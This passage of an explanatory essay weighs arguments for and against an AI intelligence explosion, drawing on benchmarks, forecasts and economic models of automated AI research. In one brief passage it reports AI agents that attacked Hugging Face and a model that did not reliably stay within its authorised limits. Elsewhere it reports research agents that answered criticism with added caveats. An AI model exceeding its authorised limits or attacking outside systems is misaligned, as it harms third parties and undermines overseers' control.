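François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, rejects the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argues that intelligence only makes sense in a particular setting. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop ordinary human abilities. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's own summary, which says that human intelligence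 lies mostly in civilisation, not in the brain, and that the environment currently limits it. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects AI to keep advancing, but at a linear pace.

Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that this average gives a world without patterns the same weight as a world with them, and the real world has patterns. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. A method that treats every possible sequence as equally likely still predicts 50-50 for the next toss. A simple rule that learns from frequencies does much better, and a person who can also spot alternating patterns does better still. For practical purposes, some minds are therefore more general than others.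 People, for example, can work on the Moon even though they didn't evolve for it, while octopuses cannot.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but a narrower version of Chollet's point about civilisation still holds. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg, in *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), distinguish a person's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. If most human power comes from techne, a more intelligent AI gains less power than one might expect unless it also has good tools and data. An AI company can give its systems the papers, code and computers that its staff use, but not the results of experiments that nobody has run.

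Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, makes a broader attack in his blog essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He lists five assumptions that he considers unsupported and answers each with a claim of his own. Some of the assumptions matter much more to the singularity view than others.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim | Does the singularity view need the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | No. AI has to be good at research, whatever else it can or cannot do |
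| People will make AI a general-purpose intelligence | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AI will not either | Partly. Improving AI takes a narrower set of skills than advancing all technology |
| Silicon can support human intelligence | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials | No. AI can think differently from people if it does the work as cheaply |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | No. A limit far above human ability is enough |
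| Superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Largely, for physical technology |

Kelly supports his first counter-claim with examples from animals. Squirrels remember thousands of hiding places for acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale of intelligence. These examples give good reason to distrust graphs that run from mouse to genius to superintelligence, but Chalmers had already shown that the argument for an explosion does not need a single scale. Kelly's last counter-claim, that thinking cannot replace experiments, is his most serious for technology outside software.

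He also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has worked on a mathematical theory of intelligence, considers this question in detail in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He uses a measure that averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The measure runs from zero to one, and only a theoretical agent that no computer can run reaches the top. Intelligence in this sense has an upper limit, as skill does in tic-tac-toe, where nobody can do better than perfect play. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the limit, but he cannot rule it out.

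He also warns against reading too much into curves that go to infinity, because the infinity can come from the choice of scale. If a chess program's score I rises steadily and reaches 1 on some date, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity on that date, even though both scores describe the same program.

Hutter's main contribution is to distinguish faster thinking from greater intelligence. He considers a society of software minds in a simulated world. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their world equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the minds, each can think longer about every observation, which should lead to better decisions. But there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from a fixed amount of information. If the extra computing power is used to run more minds, the society may invent things faster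 even though no single mind becomes more intelligent.

The middle case resembles having artificial researchers who think quickly but wait for slow experiments. Faster and more numerous researchers are enough for the singularity view if they produce enough research. But Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible even with better algorithms, which contradicts the idea that software improvements alone could cause one. He gives little argument for this, and he wrote before anyone had estimated the returns to AI research.

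### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform society. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They call AI normal as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

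Their main argument is that new methods change the world only after several slower steps. In a slide presentation with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a capability, developing products, early adoption, and wider changes in how people work. A language model is a capability, and a code editor that uses it is a product. A model's good test score does not show that the product is useful. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan cites Sam Altman's figures that, on a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using the more capable models available to them. He does not think recursive self-improvement would be an exception to slow adoption.

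Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to this position. They renamed their newsletter, previously *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay. In a guide on AI as Normal Technology, they clarified the argument, contrasted it with *AI 2027*'s scenario of very rapid progress, and announced a book for 2027. In June 2026 they still described their subject as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

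Evidence of slow adoption also comes from employment. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted Chollet's claim that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot perform a single job from 2022 from start to finish. But performing a whole job is a demanding test. AI that does most research work, with people supervising the rest, could already speed up research considerably.

The argument from adoption is also weakest inside AI companies. A hospital that wants to use AI has to deal with regulators, liability and staff who did not ask for it, but an AI company can use its own model as soon as the model works. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 were using agents that could write and edit entire files. In the Foundation for American Innovation's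 *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI takes over research and engineering. Both accounts leave open how much faster the research itself becomes. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effect of an explosion in AI software on medicine, energy and most other fields, but it would not prevent the explosion.

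### Large but bounded acceleration

A middle view is that AI may speed up its own development a great deal, but only up to a point. People who hold versions of this view give different reasons for the limit. Chollet, who also belongs among the sceptics, says on the AI Podcast that recursive self-improvement is real but usually does not explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar possibility, which they call a "growth spurt".

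Thorstad's example of the program with one slow part shows how large such a speedup could be. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of the work of AI research almost instantaneous, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes ten times as fast, so a century's worth of progress takes ten years. To fit two centuries into five years, research would have to go forty times as fast, and the part AI cannot speed up could take no more than 2.5% of the original time. A small difference in how much of the work stays slow therefore separates a century of progress in a decade from something like the singularity view.

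Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, derives a different limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which models research as a series of tests. With probability s, a researcher picks a productive hypothesis because of their intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction p of all hypotheses are productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is s + (1 − s)p. When productive hypotheses are rare, a perfect researcher (s = 1) is at most ten times as fast as one with s = 0.1. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

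The tenfold figure depends on the starting point, since a researcher with s = 0.001 would leave room for a thousandfold gain. The model also assumes that tests run one at a time, whereas a large workforce could run many at once if it had the equipment. It does show that better judgement can reduce the number of wasted tests but cannot shorten a necessary one. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields, which include much of AI research.

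Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts the result of the loop more than its speed. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence in every field. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI that improves its successors needs a way to measure improvement, so they could improve rapidly at everything that tests measure and much less at the rest.

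Progress can also continue indefinitely without exploding. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. It grows exponentially, but nobody would call that a wealth explosion. Similarly, Ord shows that a minimum time for each round of improvement rules out singular growth.

People who expect bounded acceleration agree with defenders of an explosion that AI can greatly speed up AI research, perhaps within a few years. The two groups disagree about how long each improvement keeps making the next one easier. People who expect bounded acceleration also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor, mostly about where the change would come first. These two views are partly compatible, because a company could make ten years of progress in one year while the rest of the economy took decades to absorb it.

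### Evidence that could decide between them

Some of the disagreements are about things that people could measure:

- With staff and compute held constant, does each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute an AI needs for a given performance) take less time than the last? An explosion requires this to continue over many doublings. If acceleration is bounded, the doublings get shorter for a while and then stop getting shorter.
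- As AI takes over more research tasks, how much of the total time goes to the tasks it cannot speed up? If that share approaches 100% while progress is only a few times faster than before, a bottleneck has set the limit.
- Do gains in AI research carry over to work that developers neither trained for nor tested? If they do, Reed's objection fails.
- How long does it take for a new AI capability to change output in ordinary firms, and does more capable AI shorten that delay? Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to persist even after self-improvement begins.
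- Does one developer pull further ahead with each generation of AI, or do the others catch up? A widening lead would support Yudkowsky's picture of a local explosion, and rapid catching up would support Hanson's picture of growth spread over many firms.

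## Whether AI able to do AI research will be built

Every argument about the feedback loop starts from AI that can do AI research, which nobody has publicly shown to exist yet. How near it seems depends on which of three thresholds a person has in mind.

The highest threshold is human-level ability at everything, which is the subject of many forecasts. Research-capable AI is a lower threshold, since it only has to match skilled people at AI research, at no greater cost, and could be useless at nursing or plumbing. The lowest threshold is doing part of the research, such as writing the code for an experiment that a person designed, and AI already does that every day.

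An intelligence explosion requires only AI that can do AI research, not other jobs such as nursing, because the loop consists of AI building better AI. Chalmers points out that the loop could in principle start from a system far below human intelligence overall, provided it could improve itself. He adds that humans are still the clearest example of anything with that ability.

It might also be enough for AI to do a fast-growing share of the research. The work that people still do at their old speed limits the overall pace, like the slow step in Thorstad's example of a computer program, but the limit rises as that work shrinks. AI research could therefore keep accelerating without AI taking it over on any particular day, but only while the human share keeps shrinking.

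### Two arguments that it is possible

Chalmers's first argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. Some philosophers object that such a simulation might have no mind, but for this argument only its behaviour matters. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build machines that use those processes too. The main remaining objection is that the brain is not a machine, because something nonphysical affects what it does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

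His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The main reply is that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to copy. This reply has some force, since people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, no matter how rarely that happens. But engineers can study the brains that evolution produced, so they don't have to repeat the whole process.

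Neither argument covers cost. Chalmers would count an emulated brain that needed its own power station as AI, but it would not be research-capable, because a human researcher would be cheaper. The abilities of existing systems are now better evidence than either argument.

### What current systems can do

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates how long human experts take to do each of a set of mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about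 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find where it starts to fail, and the best models had begun to solve the hardest tasks. METR therefore warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The estimates also depend a good deal on details of the method. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) later corrected its statistical model, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

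Even accurate horizons would be hard to extrapolate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold gains, so a straight line on METR's chart does not represent equal steps in ability.

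A more basic problem is that a computer has to be able to score every task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges, including that the tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes are rarely penalized. METR tried to address this in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

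Two other tests are closer to AI research and are still scored automatically. *FrontierCS 2* (FrontierCS Team, 2026) took 48 computer science papers with their code, deleted the code for each paper's contribution, and asked agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to do better than the deleted code. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 58% of its runs. This is impressive, though someone else had already chosen problems worth solving and built the tests for solutions.

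In the other test, which compared costs, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to shorten the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 documented improvements. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and no model remained cheaper than people beyond a budget of $3,300. The tested models were therefore competitive only for the cheap early gains, though later models may do better.

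### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

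By this definition, an intern does part of the research, and may need help with that part. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a research plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

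Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Some of the gap may come from staff giving AI messier work as the tools improve.

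### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of open-ended research so far. The team took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

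The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When the team surveyed its collaborators beforehand, 9 of the 11 who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half their credit unspent. The AI reviewer they consulted never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

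Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, are also the main proponents of the "normal technology" view. Still, the result fits an earlier one by Trehan and Chopra (2026), who made four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper automatically in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Three failed, and the problems included "weak scientific taste".

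Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. Current agents are close to being able to do research if most of the work consists of improving a score that a computer can check, but they are much further away if progress depends on choosing which questions to ask.

According to METR's November report on Anthropic, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people there remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. So by December 2026 AI was doing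 a large and growing part of AI research, but public evidence did not show that it could do most of that research.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

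These numbers do not represent AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewers also used a broad definition, under which AI only has to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They took their term from a narrower definition, which requires AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Some interviewees who agreed may therefore have had in mind AI that does only part of the research.

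Definitions matter even more in forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecasts steps in the automation of AI research. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports the group's estimates from December 2025. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the group's November 2026 update and explicitly disagrees with the group, putting the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when one system will pass a list of tests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel about AI that outperforms professionals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts.

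| Forecast | What has to exist | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, December 2025 | AI that develops software almost on its own | May 2031 |
| AI Futures, November 2026, as Mowshowitz presents it | AI that can fully automate AI research | An even chance or better in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes tests of conversation, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
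| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |

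The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, which shows how much wording can matter. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to take over every occupation.

The late and early dates also conflict less than they seem to. AI that outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation would also outperform AI researchers, so AI able to do AI research should arrive no later than that, and perhaps much earlier. Someone can consistently expect automated AI research in 2030 and AI that matches top lawyers and managers in 2050.

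Different definitions do not explain all of the variation in forecasts. In December 2025, AI Futures expected AI that writes software almost alone in 2031. By November 2026, it gave at least even odds that AI would automate all of AI research in 2027. The second milestone is harder, yet its forecast date is more than three years earlier. Forecasts that move this far in a year are a poor basis for confidence in any particular date.

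### What could stop it

Current methods may not produce AI that can do AI research. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text do not learn how the physical world works. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI will match humans at everything, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will be able to do AI research, because most of that research happens on a computer.

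The gap in judgement is a more relevant technical doubt. Training on answers that a computer can check works for coding and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the missing training feedback if they can tell good research from bad. Their experiment could not show that AI reviewers can do this, because it included no good papers.

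The other possibility is that people decide to stop, and in 2026 developers did stop some of their work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra models received 59% less computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the restriction mostly moved the research to other models.

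According to the Associated Press, a broader pause followed in September, covering training, testing and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December.

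Developers will therefore give up time and revenue when they consider a model unsafe, but so far they have done so only for weeks or months. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model for its own research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

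A longer halt would need rivals and governments to agree. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company announced its research intern. Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call to slow down, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. A halt by some companies would delay research-capable AI. To prevent it, governments would have to stop every developer able to build it, which would become harder as chips and training methods became cheaper.

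## How much research a workforce of AIs would get done

If developers build AI that can do AI research, the amount of extra research depends on how many copies run, how fast each works, how good its work is, and what share of the research tasks it can do. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers. This is an estimate of the number of copies, and it assumes that each copy can do everything an expert does.

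### Copies, speed and quality

A hundred copies of an AI put in as many hours of work as one copy running a hundred times as fast, but the results differ. The copies often duplicate each other's work. If progress scales with the number of copies raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.5, a hundred copies make only ten times as much progress as one. A single fast researcher avoids most of this waste because it finishes each step before choosing the next, but it still has to wait for experiments. Extra speed therefore helps most with work like a long proof, where each step builds on the last, while extra copies help most when there are many separate ideas to test.

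Having more researchers does not easily make up for having weaker ones. The research equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

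Whether having many researchers can make up for their lower ability depends on how easy their results are to check. If each student has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, and a computer can recognise the solution, a thousand students working independently have a 63% chance of solving it, and ten thousand almost certainly will. If nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, the group also has to pick out the right attempt, and weak researchers are likely to be bad at that. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of their attempts may be worth far fewer than a thousand independent ones.

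Cunningham and colleagues try to put quality and quantity on one scale. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and older estimates of how far extra computation can make up for a less capable model. Their figures imply that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of it would be equivalent to between 11 and 120 copies of the older model. That may be about right for tasks both models can do, but no number of copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would replace the newer model on a task the older one always fails.

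The quality of current AI also varies widely between tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour during an open-ended investigation, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but it does not show that Mythos Preview's judgement is better than a researcher's, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

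Because of this unevenness, Tadepalli does not give AI a single level of research ability, and instead asks what share of research tasks it can perform. (Within each task, the model still assumes that enough cheap, adequate work is as good as outstanding work.)

### The limit set by tasks AI cannot do

Thorstad's example of a program with one slow part also applies to research. If AI does 90% of research tasks and no task can stand in for another, people can spend all their time on the other 10%, but output rises at most tenfold, however many AIs the company runs.

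In practice, tasks can partly stand in for one another. A team that gets its code almost free can test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Economists measure how easily this can happen with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, tasks cannot replace each other at all. Between zero and one, they can do so to some extent, but every task remains essential. For this range, Tadepalli derives the most that a fixed human staff could produce with unlimited AI labour:

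maximum output = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) × output of the staff without AI

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, weighted by the working time they take. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1−α), and the abundant output of the automated tasks makes up for some of the human work, which multiplies it again by (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With α at 0.9 and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main estimate, these factors are 10 and about 37, so the ceiling is about 370 times the original output. With α at 0.5, they are 2 and about 3, so the ceiling is about six times the original output.

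Reaching the ceiling would take unlimited AI labour. The table uses the full version of Tadepalli's model to show how much research limited amounts would get done, again with σ = 0.61. AI labour is measured in researcher-equivalents, and output without AI is 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff | 1,000 times the staff | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
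| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | about 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | about 960 | about 134,000 |

Increasing AI labour from ten to a thousand times the human staff raises output by only about a third when AI can do half the tasks, but almost ninetyfold when it can do 99% of them. The workforce that Chan and colleagues describe, thousands of times as large as a company's human staff, would therefore make a huge difference to research only once AI could do most of the tasks.

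These numbers depend heavily on σ. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 when σ is zero (the most pessimistic case), 100 when it is 0.5, and about 760,000 when it is 0.83 (the top of the range Tadepalli considers). The value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation by the research group Epoch AI. Economists generally base such values on how whole economies substitute machines for workers, and nobody has measured σ well for AI research, so the figure of 370 is an illustration.

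*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. It calls essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth of American businesses from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines for tasks already automated. This fits the pattern in the table, where doing more of the same tasks soon stops helping. In their simulations of the future, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the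 computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links are gone.

Both the history and the simulations are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. Their model also covers an economy full of physical work. People do most AI research on computers, so that research could lose its weak links decades before the whole economy does. The results therefore challenge the claim that all technology would soon advance rapidly more than the claim that AI software would.

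### What trials and surveys have found

The most careful experiment, though also the most out of date, is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed, but the AI tools they used are now several generations old.

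METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, although both confidence intervals include no effect. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

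Experiments are becoming harder to run, so most of the newer evidence comes from self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The typical respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two figures differ because people use AI for tasks that would take a long time by hand but don't matter very much. For example, someone who uses AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day may have added little to the project.

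These answers may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who like AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

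Anthropic has reported larger gains. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely an overestimate. They calculate that even a fourfold gain amounts to only about 9% per point on the capabilities index since early 2025, and that AI progress would need about 15% per point to sustain its own acceleration.

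Anthropic relied mainly on a much smaller survey, of 16 staff members, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### From more code to more research

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reporting. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

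Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how much the extra code raises research productivity, though not all his colleagues agree with him. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the figure is between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, as the first METR trial suggests it might, the figure is only about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

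Kwa concludes from the same calculation that σ between coding and other research work is probably at least 0.5. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and planning, even instant coding would free only the half of researchers' time that they had spent on code. They could then complete at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. This is some of the little evidence from inside an AI company that tasks can partly replace one another, but it is considerably weaker if much of the extra code is of little use. Kwa says his colleagues at METR now produce plenty of such code, including a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on each other.

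Evidence from outside the AI companies also shows results growing much less than activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads are a demanding measure, because people don't use more programs just because developers write more. But the gap between coding activity and releases arises before any customer is involved, and it is what one would expect if testing, design and coordination were now limiting output. Inside Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

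Making researchers more productive also speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress depends on compute for experiments as well. In the document it published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not in research judgement. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. Kwa uses a rule of thumb by which progress doubles when researchers are 3.5 times as productive, and speeds up by a factor of 1.8 when they are 2.8 times as productive.

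If the observed gain was fourfold, these estimates of what a doubling requires range from 3.5 to about 40. The same survey result can therefore mean that a company is almost at a doubling or far from it. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast doesn't settle which is true, because the speedup may partly reflect more chips and staff.

### From partial to full automation

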